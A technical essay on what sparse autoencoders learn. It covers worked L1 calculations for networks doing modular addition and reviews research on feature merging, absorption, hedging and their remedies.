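If two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations perfectly, the SAE loss is lower for the one with the smaller L1 penalty. Networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as points on circles, where the L1 penalty is easy to calculate, so we can predict which dictionary the loss favors before training one.

### Seven numbers on a circle

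For addition modulo 7, an embedding with one key frequency would place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, taken here to have radius 1. The algorithm's variables are the cosine and sine of each point's angle. Latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary of Fourier features needs four latents: plus cosine, minus cosine, plus sine and minus sine. The number 1 is at 51 degrees, with a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, so its L1 norm, the sum of its latent activations, is about 1.4. The average L1 norm over all seven numbers is 1.27.

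Another dictionary has seven latents, each pointing directly at one number. Every number then has an L1 norm of 1, because the straight line to a point is shorter than the path along one axis and then the other.

This only works if the encoder can switch on one latent at a time. Let $u$ be the unit vector pointing at a number, and let its latent compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(5\,u\cdot x - 4)$$

At the latent's own number, $u \cdot x$ is 1 and the activation is 1. At the next number round the circle, $u \cdot x$ is 0.62, so the expression in brackets is negative and the activation is 0. The other numbers are further away, so the activation is 0 there too. Both dictionaries therefore rebuild the circle perfectly, and the one without sines or cosines has the lower loss.

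### Five frequencies at once

The gap widens with more frequencies. An idealized version of the embedding that Nanda and colleagues found has $p = 113$ and five key frequencies, each with a circle of radius 1. Each number has a position on all five circles, so it is a point in ten dimensions. The Fourier dictionary has 20 latents, of which about 10 are active on any input, and its L1 is five times 1.27, or about 6.4. The dictionary with one latent per number has 113 latents, of which only one is active at a time, and its L1 is the length of the whole vector, $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

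The encoder can still isolate every number. All 113 vectors have the same length, so each has its largest dot product with itself. For the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, that product is 5, while the vectors for two different numbers never have a product above 2.6. A threshold between 2.6 and 5 therefore separates each number from the rest.

One latent per number still has a lower L1 than the Fourier dictionary when the circles differ in size, as they do in real networks. With radii $r_k$, the L1 is $\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}$ for one latent per number and about $1.27\sum_k r_k$ for the Fourier dictionary. The number of frequencies matters more. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured how energy was spread across frequencies in networks that had learned to add modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding, although one of them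 was frequency zero, a constant that the SAE's bias can supply. In ordinary MLPs, the top five held only about 75%. A Fourier dictionary for those MLPs would need more latents and have a higher L1, so the prediction is stronger there.

MMCS would easily distinguish the two outcomes. A latent that points at one number has a cosine similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{5}$ with any single sine or cosine direction. The one-per-number dictionary would therefore have an MMCS of about 0.45, compared with 1 for the Fourier dictionary, even though both dictionaries span the same ten dimensions.

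### When the two inputs are added

In the Pizza network, attention averages the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, so the MLP receives an input proportional to the sum of the two embeddings. This makes a third dictionary possible, with one latent for each of the 6,441 unordered pairs of numbers.

| Activations | Each latent stands for | Latents | Active at once | Mean L1 | Exact with a one-layer ReLU encoder? |
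|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one number | plus or minus a sine or cosine | 20 | about 10 | 6.4 | yes |
| one number | a number | 113 | 1 | 2.24 | yes |
| sum of two | plus or minus a sine or cosine | 20 | about 10 | 8.1 | yes |
| sum of two | a number | 113 | 2 | 4.5 | no |
| sum of two | an unordered pair | 6,441 | 1 | 3.2 at most | no |

The L1 penalty alone would favour a separate latent for each input pair, but dictionary size is one obstacle. An SAE with eight latents per neuron on a 512-neuron layer has 4,096 latents, which is more than enough for one per number but too few for one per pair.

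The encoder is a harder obstacle. Any linear score for the pair (3, 8) is the average of the scores for (3, 3) and (8, 8), so a ReLU latent that fires on (3, 8) must also fire on at least one of those two pairs, however it is trained.

Latents for single numbers also fail, but the reason is less obvious. To rebuild the sum exactly, the latent for 3 must have the same activation whatever the other number is. But its score depends on the other number through a mixture of waves at the five key frequencies, and no such mixture can stay constant across 112 numbers and jump at the remaining one. If the latent simply points at 3, the pair (3, 15) scores only 1.2, while (19, 19), which has no 3, scores 5.2.

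So for summed embeddings, the encoder can implement the Fourier dictionary but not the dictionaries with lower L1, at least not exactly. An SAE might still learn an approximate version of one of these, with some reconstruction error but a lower L1. The calculation does not settle whether it would.

Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations have no L1 term in their loss. With $k = 1$, only the latent most closely aligned with the input stays active, which is enough to isolate a pair. With $k$ of 10 or more, the Fourier latents also reconstruct every input perfectly, so the loss gives no reason to expect one dictionary over the other.

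### What SAEs learn on artificial circles

There is good evidence for the first part of the prediction, though it comes from artificial data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points spread around a unit circle. When the SAEs had more than the four latents a Fourier basis needs, they divided the circle into shorter arcs, with each latent firing on its own arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. Each added latent lowered the loss only slightly, as expected if L1 can drop from 1.27 to 1 at best, but the loss kept falling for dozens of latents. On spheres of higher dimension, it was still falling at 10,000 latents.

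When they then varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the tiling disappeared. The SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, which on a circle is the Fourier dictionary.

A fixed threshold can pick out a direction only if the radius stays roughly constant. In the seven-number example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(5u\cdot x - 4)$ does not fire on its own number at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 2 it also fires on the neighbouring numbers, since $5 \times 1.25 - 4$ is positive.

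The embedding of a single number has a fixed length, because the network stores one vector per number, so tiling is more likely there. For the sum of two embeddings, the length on any one circle ranges from nearly 0 to 2, which favors the Fourier dictionary. But the variations partly cancel across five circles, so the total length is usually within about a sixth of its average. Neither case that Michaud and colleagues tested closely matches this.

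The number of active latents, $k$, also matters, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, in 128 dimensions and trained top-$k$ SAEs with 512 latents. Near $k = 4$, a small fixed group of latents spanned each shape, which for a circle means recovering its plane. With a smaller $k$, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated latents. With a larger $k$, many redundant latents fired on every point. In these experiments, the SAE recovered a circle's plane only within a narrow range of $k$, which the experimenter has to choose without knowing the answer.

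Bhalla and colleagues also looked at the days of the week in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The seven days form a loop, like the numbers 0 to 6 above, and the SAE latents the team examined were selective for particular days.

### SAEs on networks that add

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test of the prediction above, which is to train SAEs or transcoders on a network that has grokked modular addition or a group operation and compare the latents with the network's own sines and cosines.

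Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained a small network with 48 hidden neurons to add modulo 53 and used SAEs to follow how many features it held as training went on. Their measure starts from the share $p_i$ of total activation that belongs to latent $i$, and computes

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

$F$ is 20 if 20 latents share the activity equally, and lower if a few of them dominate. $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to get unseen pairs right. It also correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of how complex a trained network is.

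Bereska and colleagues interpret the drop in $F$ as a change from a lookup table to the rule of modular addition, which fits what else is known about grokking. However, $F$ only counts latents, and the researchers did not compare the latents with Fourier features. $F$ would also drop if the dictionary went from hundreds of latents for particular input pairs to 53 latents for particular sums. The researchers used a single random seed and describe this part of their work as exploratory.

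Another of their experiments suggests a reason to doubt that SAEs suit this kind of task. They compressed the activations of transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks never used superposition to store more features than they had dimensions, and they stopped working when they had too few dimensions. Bereska and colleagues think this is because algorithms use the same variables on every input and so lack sparsity.

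The same is true of modular addition with a modulus of 113, where $\cos(w_k a)$ is never zero and $\sin(w_k a)$ is zero only when $a$ is. Sparse dictionaries rely on the assumption that few features are present at a time, which holds for facts like "the number is 57" but not for the variables the network computes with.

### Two methods without a sparsity penalty

The penalty produces latents for single numbers in the calculation. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a method without a penalty, which only rotates and rescales a layer's activations and never uses more directions than the layer has dimensions. The method first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and rescales these to equal variance. It then uses the gradients of the next layer's features to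 choose new axes within that space, and drops directions that have no effect on the next layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to five transformers that add modulo 113 and examined the ten most important directions at each of three points in the network. A good direction should follow a single frequency. In each network, between 13 and 18 of the 30 directions had over 90% of their variance in a single Fourier term. Plain PCA also gave between 13 and 18 such directions in four of the networks, but only 5 in the other. They concluded that their method had no consistent advantage on this measure.

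The method was better than PCA at discarding directions that the network does not use. At the middle point, PCA kept about 14 unused directions across the five networks, and the new basis kept 3. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one network because its results were the simplest, and in it the connections between directions mostly fell into separate groups for frequencies 49, 38 and 36. The results for the other networks were less tidy. On language models the method brought no substantial improvement, and Bushnaq and colleagues thought that SAE features were easier for people to interpret.

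About half the leading directions is a modest score for a task with a known answer. The simplified embedding helps explain this score. With five equal circles, the activations vary equally in all ten dimensions, so PCA cannot distinguish the circles and can return any mixture of them. Real networks have unequal circles, which are easier to separate, but PCA can still mix frequencies of similar strength.

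Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reports much higher scores with a different approach. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by asking whether the same changes to the weights would affect the outputs on both:

$$K_{ij}(x_1,x_2)=\sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_i(x_1)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f_j(x_2)}{\partial W_\mu}$$

Here $f_i$ is the network's $i$-th output and the sum runs over all its weights $W_\mu$. An eigenvector of this kernel assigns a number to every input, so we can compare it with a function such as $\cos(w_k a)$.

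Lin first used an MLP that adds modulo 29 and uses all 14 possible frequencies. A sine and a cosine at each frequency give four families of 28 functions, one each for $a$, $b$, their sum and their difference. The leading eigenvectors came in two blocks of 56. The first block matched the functions of $a$ and $b$, with an overlap of about 27.5 out of 28 for each family. The second matched the functions of the sum and the difference, with an overlap of about 26.5, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

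In a transformer with two key frequencies, 1 and 12, the perfect score was 4. In each layer examined, the leading eigenvectors scored about 3.9 when compared with the Fourier features of the inputs or of the sum, while random vectors scored less than 0.2.

### A matching subspace is not a set of variables

Lin's score adds up the squared dot products between every eigenvector in a block and every Fourier feature. Rotating the eigenvectors within their block leaves the score unchanged, so a block could score a perfect 4 even if its first vector mixed frequencies 1 and 12 equally. The score therefore tests only the weakest of the three standards for success, which the raw neurons also meet.

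Another limitation for the MLP is that a score of 27.5 out of 28 is equally good evidence for Fourier features and for a lookup table with one entry per number. The 28 functions of $a$ span every function on the numbers 0 to 28 that averages to zero, and so do the 29 functions "$a$ is 0", "$a$ is 1" and so on, once their averages are removed.

Some of the match was also present before training, when the first block already overlapped with the Fourier features of $a$ and $b$. Lin attributes this to the kernel, which at that stage is nearly zero unless two inputs share a number and treats all numbers alike. Any kernel with these properties has sines and cosines among its eigenvectors. The second block is more informative about learning because its overlap with the sum grew during training, fastest around the start of grokking.

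The transformer result is the most useful because the network's four Fourier features are a small part of the 28 possible ones, so the method did find which frequencies it uses. Lin describes all of these results as correlational because the experiments did not test whether changing the eigenvectors changed the network's answers.

### Could an SAE express the Pizza network at all?

It is hard to say what an SAE should find in the MLP of a Pizza network, because the activations don't reduce to a shorter list of features. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical integral. The frequencies, the order of the neurons and two overall scales almost entirely determine the shape of the activations.

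One way to see what is available is to split the activations into waves across the neurons. Take a single frequency, with neurons whose phases $\phi_i$ are spread evenly around the circle. Write $\theta$ for half the summed angle, and leave aside the factor that depends on $a - b$. Neuron $i$ then has the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi_i)] = \frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{1}{2}\cos(\theta+\phi_i)+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos(2\theta+2\phi_i)-\dots$$

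The constant term accounts for 41% of the squared length of the activation vector, the wave in $\theta$ for 50%, and the wave in $2\theta$ for 9%. Only the wave in $2\theta$ carries the doubled angle, and the output weights use no other term.

So the variable has its own plane, and an SAE could in principle have latents for it. But an SAE that ignored that plane would still reconstruct 91% of the squared length, and the loss would reward it mainly for describing components that the network discards. Chughtai and colleagues' network on rearrangements of five items had the same problem.

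The doubt is more justified for the integral itself, which depends on each neuron's output phase being twice its input phase. This is a relation between two sets of weights, neither of which is given to an SAE trained on the activations between them.

A transcoder is better suited, since each of its latents has an input direction, a ReLU and an output direction, like a neuron. It could therefore act as a smaller Pizza network that approximates the integral with fewer, wider rectangles. Five evenly spaced phases per frequency would bring the error below 10%, about as low as in most of the trained networks that Yip and colleagues measured, though training might not find this solution.

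### Is one latent per sum a compound feature?

After the MLP, the network's variables are sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$, so the sum has a position on five circles, as each input did. If the activations contained nothing else, the same calculation would give an L1 of 2.24 for a dictionary with one latent for each of the 113 possible sums, and 6.4 for the Fourier latents.

Finding such latents would be less clearly a failure. Unlike a latent for the pair (3, 54), the latent for "the sum is 57" fires on 113 ordered pairs, including pairs that were missing from the dictionary's training data. The network has an output for each possible sum, so a latent for 57 is the right variable at the output.

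In the hidden layer, a single sum is a compound feature, because it stands for one particular combination of positions on five circles. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues show that the network uses the frequencies as separate parts. In a dictionary with one latent per sum, removing one frequency would alter all 113 latents, and none of them would correspond to that frequency. The dictionary would correctly capture the information in the layer but not how the layer represents it.

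A transcoder that reads the MLP's input cannot have a latent that fires on all pairs with one particular sum and no others, at least when attention only averages the embeddings. In that case, a latent's score is some function of $a$ plus the same function of $b$. The average score over all pairs with a given sum is the same for every sum, because each number appears once as $a$ and once as $b$. If a latent fires on every pair that adds to 57, its average score is above the threshold, so it must also fire on at least one pair for every other sum. An SAE placed after the MLP can have a latent for a single sum.

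### Representations with more than two dimensions

The same reasoning extends to other groups, and it carries over directly when the order of the two inputs does not matter. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out that every finite group of this kind amounts to modular addition on several numbers side by side. Exclusive-or on strings of bits is the case where every modulus is 2. Each Fourier feature is then +1 or −1, so a network that uses four of them has an L1 of 4 with Fourier latents and 2 with one latent per string.

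Groups such as $S_5$, the rearrangements of five items, need larger matrices. Suppose a layer holds the $d^2$ entries of an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix for each group element. The squares of the entries sum to $d$, so the vector of entries has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is the L1 of a dictionary with one latent per group element. No entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, so each absolute value is at least as large as its square, and the absolute values sum to at least $d$. A dictionary with latents for the entries therefore has an L1 at least $\sqrt{d}$ times as large.

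For the four-dimensional standard representation of $S_5$, one latent per rearrangement gives an L1 of 2, and latents for the matrix entries give between 4 and 8. A rearrangement is easy to isolate because its matrix has a dot product of 4 with itself and at most 2 with any other. The closest matrices are those of rearrangements that differ from it by a single swap. As with addition, this holds for the matrix of one element, but once the layer adds the matrices for two inputs, latents for pairs are subject to the same limit as before.

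$S_5$ also allows an intermediate dictionary with 25 latents, one for each statement of the form "item 1 moves to position 5". These statements correspond to the cosets in Stander and colleagues' account of these networks. The latents' directions come from the same pairs of evenly spaced vectors that Wu and colleagues found in the neurons. Each rearrangement activates exactly five latents. The latents reconstruct the matrix perfectly, a one-layer encoder can compute them, and their L1 is 4.

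The matrix entries need 32 latents, counting positive and negative values separately, and their average L1 is above 4 for any choice of axes. So the coset dictionary is smaller and has a lower average L1, even if the network computes with the matrices. An SAE that learned cosets would therefore be weak evidence for the coset account, because its loss is lower for cosets than for matrix entries whether the network computes with cosets or with matrices.

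## When do dictionaries learn combinations in place of their parts?

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture ran the first well-known test of an SAE on planted features. It drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, added up about five of them for each sample, and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the sums. The SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely, even when the dictionary had several times as many latents as there were features, and the penalty could vary almost tenfold without spoiling the result. The researchers had thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, and this did happen when the penalty was too weak.

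The success depended partly on how the features occurred together. Conjecture made some features much more common than others and correlated them at random, so the presence of one could make another more or less likely. But the presence of one never guaranteed another, and each had its own randomly drawn strength. With five of 512 features active, two typical features would appear together in about one sample in 10,000 if they were independent, so a latent reserved for that pair would hardly ever be useful.

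### Why sparsity favours merging

Some features occur together much more often than that. In *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty then favours a single latent for the combination. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents have an activation of 1 each, so the L1 is 2. A compound latent pointing along the sum needs an activation equal to the sum's length:

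$$g_1+g_2=\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g_1+g_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Its L1 is therefore 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good.

This saves nothing if the separate latents fire too, so the encoder has to switch them off. A commenter on Till's post showed that one layer is enough. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the two features, each either 0 or 1, then only one of these three latents is active at a time:

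$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Till pointed out that the compound latent may take a rare feature's place in the dictionary. Suppose an SAE has three latents and the data has three features, two of them common and often found together. The SAE can give each feature a latent, or it can use the third latent for the pair and leave out the rare feature. With the earlier loss function and $\lambda = 0.1$, the second option has a lower loss once the pair is about 16 times as common as the rare feature.

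A larger dictionary has room for both, but also for more compounds. If the two common features occur in varying proportions, extra latents can cover different mixtures of them. Till used this to explain why larger dictionaries for language models contain increasingly specific latents. One small dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger one had separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. These latents could combine a feature for the word with features for the topics.

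### Two sets of two features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on the smallest case they could construct, the two pairs of planted features mentioned earlier. Every sample contained $x_1$ or $x_2$ from one pair and $y_1$ or $y_2$ from the other, and the four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the network's two-dimensional activations.

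In one version, both features in a sample had the same strength. All five SAEs shown for the main setting learned directions between the axes, which stand for pairs, and only one learned any true feature. When Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the penalty over two orders of magnitude, only one combination of settings produced an SAE with mostly correct latents. In another version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the four pairs more cleanly than before. At high learning rates and low penalties, some SAEs learned the true features, but others trained with the same settings learned pairs and had a lower loss.

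They also tried Till's proposed remedy of penalising latents for pointing in similar directions, but both versions failed. Penalising the average cosine similarity between latents changed nothing, because the four pair directions are the four true ones rotated by 45 degrees and so are equally far apart. Penalising the absolute value of the similarity either left the pairs in place or made some latents collapse onto each other. Once two latents coincide and are perpendicular to the other two, each one's absolute similarities to the other three add up to 1. To separate, one of them would have to pass through an angle where its total is 2.12, so the penalty keeps them together.

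The commenters' objection that these data do not favour the planted features over the pairs can be checked by working out the L1 for both dictionaries. The table assumes that the network stores all four features at length 1 and the SAE reconstructs them perfectly:

| Samples | Mean L1, latents for features | Mean L1, latents for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| one feature from each set, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
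| one feature from each set, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% a single feature, 25% one from each set | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The objection holds for the first two rows, where the pair latents have the lower loss.

Anders and colleagues added the experiment in the last row to meet this objection. They let 75% of the samples contain just one feature, so the SAE usually saw the true features on their own. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect. The sparsity penalty cannot fully explain these failures, because latents for single features have the lower L1 once about 22% of samples contain a single feature. A strong penalty makes perfect reconstruction impossible and could change this comparison, but it seems more likely that training often stopped at a suboptimal solution.

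Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink with larger sets of features. Two sets of two contain four features and form four pairs, while two sets of ten contain 20 features and form 100 pairs. Each pair is then much rarer than its parts, so a latent for it is less useful. The larger number of pairs helps if the dictionary is too small to hold them all. With 100 latents and equal feature strengths, the L1 norm would still be lower for piece-by-pair latents (1.41) than for single-feature latents (2). A one-layer encoder can isolate each pair by adding the scores of its two features and subtracting 1. SAEs for language models usually have many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so a large number of possible pairs doesn't by itself rule out compound latents for the common ones.

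### Feature absorption

Compound latents can form more easily when one feature implies another. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) identified this problem in language models, where latents that seemed to represent a clear concept failed to fire on some examples of it. For instance, one latent seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". The latent for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter.

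*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) reproduces this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature is present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When they occur independently, the SAE recovers all four. The experiment then makes one of the rarer features occur only when the common one is present, in the way that every labrador is a dog. This is enough to change what the SAE learns:

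| Sample | Activation of "dog" latent | Activation of "labrador" latent |
|---|---|---|
| a dog of another breed | 0.99 | 0 |
| a labrador | 0 | 1.42 |

The labrador latent still fires only on labradors, but its decoder direction now points halfway between "labrador" and "dog", so it reconstructs both features by itself. The dog latent's decoder direction is still correct, but its encoder has gained a negative weight on the labrador feature. On a labrador, this weight cancels the score from the dog feature, and the dog latent stays off. The L1 on labradors falls from 2 to 1.41, as in Till's example.

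Unlike ordinary merging, absorption needs no extra latent. Two features that can each occur alone produce three situations (either one alone, or both together), so a dictionary with a compound latent needs three latents. Labradors are always dogs, so there are only two situations, a Labrador or another dog, and two latents can cover them. Absorption therefore lowers the loss under any positive L1 penalty, without worsening reconstruction or enlarging the dictionary. The toy SAE showed absorption with a penalty coefficient of 0.00003.

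It is also harder to notice than an ordinary compound latent, which at least fires on a recognisable combination. The dog latent looks like a correct latent that sometimes fails to fire for no visible reason. MMCS falls only to 0.93, the average of 0.71 for the labrador direction and 1 for each of the dog direction and the other two features.

In real networks, a feature's strength varies from one input to the next. When the experimenters slightly varied the strength of the common feature, the general latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one. The general latent had an activation of 0.20 when both features were at strength 1, and it switched off when the common feature's strength fell to 0.75. The specific latent reconstructs the two features in a fixed proportion, so the general latent adds a correction when the common feature is stronger than usual.

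Absorption can also happen when the implication has exceptions. In another version, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.005, the general latent still fired at 0.61 when both features were present. With a penalty of 0.02, it stopped firing there, and the specific latent represented the specific feature both with and without the general one. That latent pointed roughly midway between the two features, so when the specific feature occurred alone, it reconstructed about half of each. This produced a large error on rare samples but a lower L1 on common ones.

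### When are the true features the best solution?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a condition that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet, leaving aside the limits of the encoder. It can be written simply for two latents whose activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ are sometimes zero. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean of $z_1$ and $\theta$ the angle between the two decoder directions. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

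$$\frac{z_1}{\mu_1}-1$$

takes on samples where $z_2 = 0$. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

Independent features pass this test. When one is absent, the other is sometimes absent too, which gives a value of −1. If each feature is present in at most half the samples, its largest values give at least 1. The range then includes every possible cosine, so latents for the true features are stable whatever the angle between those features.

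The features "dog" and "labrador" do not satisfy the condition. When there is no dog, the labrador feature is always zero, so the range contains only −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both latents would have to point in the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" is therefore never optimal under an L1 penalty. After absorption, the latents stand for "labrador" and "dog of another breed". These never occur together, and each is sometimes absent while the other is present, so they can satisfy the condition.

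If a dictionary passes this test, no small change to its existing latents lowers the loss, but adding another latent still may. With the penalty written as $2\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, Dorrell shows that a new latent can help if the reconstruction error on any sample is longer than $\lambda$. The L1 penalty reduces each active latent by $\lambda$ below its correct value. If two perpendicular latents are active, the error has length $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, so a compound latent for that sample would lower the loss. True features can thus be stable in a dictionary of the right size but not optimal in a larger one. With enough latents, an optimal solution has one for each distinct direction in the data, which for the embedding in modular addition means one per number.

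Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reached a more favourable result with an objective that limits each sample to $K$ active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ true features, that the feature directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine which features are in it, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. Any dictionary with fewer latents than there are features must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

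The coloured shapes do not contradict the theorem, although compound latents describe them more sparsely than separate colour and shape latents do. If colour and shape always have the same strength, the data consist of just 15 directions and do not meet the theorem's assumptions. If the strengths varied independently, no finite set of compound latents could match every object with a single active latent. Anders and colleagues did vary the strengths, but their network stored the features of each set in opposite directions. The theorem does not cover that case either, because opposite features cancel when added.

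The two theories also differ on hierarchies. Peng and colleagues proved that a large enough dictionary can recover when a parent feature and its children are present, although the decoder directions may mix them. Making the parent latent fire alongside the child always adds to an L1 penalty, whereas a limit on the number of active latents adds no penalty until the limit is reached. The theorem also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary enough to prevent the exact cancellation seen in the toy model.

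They found some support for this in SAEs trained on a Gemini text-embedding model. As the dictionary grew, its best latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest one. Chanin and colleagues had found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. The later result suggests that size and sparsity need to change together, at least for some features.

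*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studied SAEs that keep a fixed average number of latents active. The latents mixed correlated features to improve reconstruction when this number was too low, and setting it too high let the SAE reconstruct the data with other mixtures. So this number has to be near the true number of features per sample.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Compound latents can appear without any pressure for sparsity. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features because this improves reconstruction. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature A and none for feature B, which is perpendicular to A. If B is more common when A is present, adding some of B's direction to the latent for A reduces the average error. The best amount is the difference between two probabilities:

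$$P(B \mid A)-P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If features A and B both have strength 1 and a latent fires exactly when A is present, the latent gains a share of B's direction equal to the difference between B's frequency with A and without it. For example, if B occurs in 30% of samples with A and 10% of samples without it, the latent for A gains 0.2 of B's direction. If the features are independent, the difference is zero, and the SAE's constant bias vector can account for B's average.

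This is compatible with another theorem by Peng and colleagues, which guarantees that small dictionaries recover the most common features. The guarantee covers only features that are common enough compared with all the features the dictionary has no room for, taken together. If many of the missing features are fairly common, it covers few features, and hedging can occur.

### Training may not reach the best solution

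Training does not always find the dictionary that is optimal in theory. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, set out to find when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges them. The experiment planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and made some of them parent–child pairs, in which the child never occurred without the parent. For two such features, an existing proof shows that the optimal dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child together.

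In 200 training runs, the SAEs did neither. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. Between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on a typical sample, compared with only 2% to 3% of the true features. Doubling the training time for one setting did not help, and 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure gave the same result. Making more features hierarchical had little effect, and the SAEs failed even with no parent–child pairs.

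This result looks very different from Conjecture's success with a similar kind of SAE. One likely reason is that Plascencia's features were more crowded. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16 in Conjecture's 256 dimensions and about 1/8 in Plascencia's 64. Without parent–child pairs, Plascencia's samples also contained about eight features instead of five, so each feature received more interference from the others. Plascencia left the cause open. It could be the one-layer encoder, the large number of features or the path that training takes.

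The encoder may be one reason dictionaries learn combinations in place of their parts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that working out which features are present is difficult even when all their directions are known. Mathematical guarantees for sparse dictionaries usually assume a method that searches for the best code for each sample. An SAE computes the code in one step, which may be too simple. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparse coding can recover individual features from superposition if the directions meet certain conditions, but this does not guarantee that an SAE's encoder will find them.

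Training can also get stuck in simpler cases. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never fires. The reconstruction is poor, but training cannot improve it because the gradient is zero. They also show that reconstruction can be perfect even when no latent matches a true feature, because several dictionaries can produce the same output.

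*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights recovers the features fully when they are so sparse that usually only one is present. When several are present, the recovered features can shrink or vanish. In one example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and the SAE outputs 0.2 and 0. The activation contains only the difference between the two strengths, so no method could recover both from that activation alone.

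### Remedies and their costs

Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder, since the dog latent has a negative encoder weight on "labrador" but its decoder direction doesn't include "labrador" at all. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore forces the two to share weights. This removed absorption from the four-feature model and from a harder version with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction in the harder version was no longer perfect. Commenters added that earlier SAEs had shared weights, and that going back to them makes the codes for real models much less sparse. Shared weights would not help with the pairs that Anders and colleagues found, because a latent pointing along a diagonal can use the same direction to detect a pair and to reconstruct it.

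Matryoshka SAEs handle hierarchies differently, using nested dictionaries that each have to reconstruct the data without the latents outside them. The smallest dictionary has to cover general features, because it has no room for specific ones. Plascencia notes that earlier work on a synthetic tree of features found less absorption with this design. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, and narrow dictionaries merge correlated features. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka SAE to reduce this merging.

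Some SAEs limit the number of active latents, and *Sparse but Wrong* describes a way to estimate the right limit from the data. The method found the true number in toy models. The right limit depends on the training data, so it has to be estimated again for each new dataset. The paper also found that most commonly used SAEs for language models have too few active latents.

Other remedies require more knowledge about the features. Tang and colleagues fix some latents to directions already known to be correct, which they call feature anchoring, and report much better recovery of the remaining features on synthetic data. Cui and colleagues give less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that many features share. Their SAEs produced more interpretable latents, but the method requires an estimate of how mixed each dimension is and, by design, allows larger errors in the most mixed ones.

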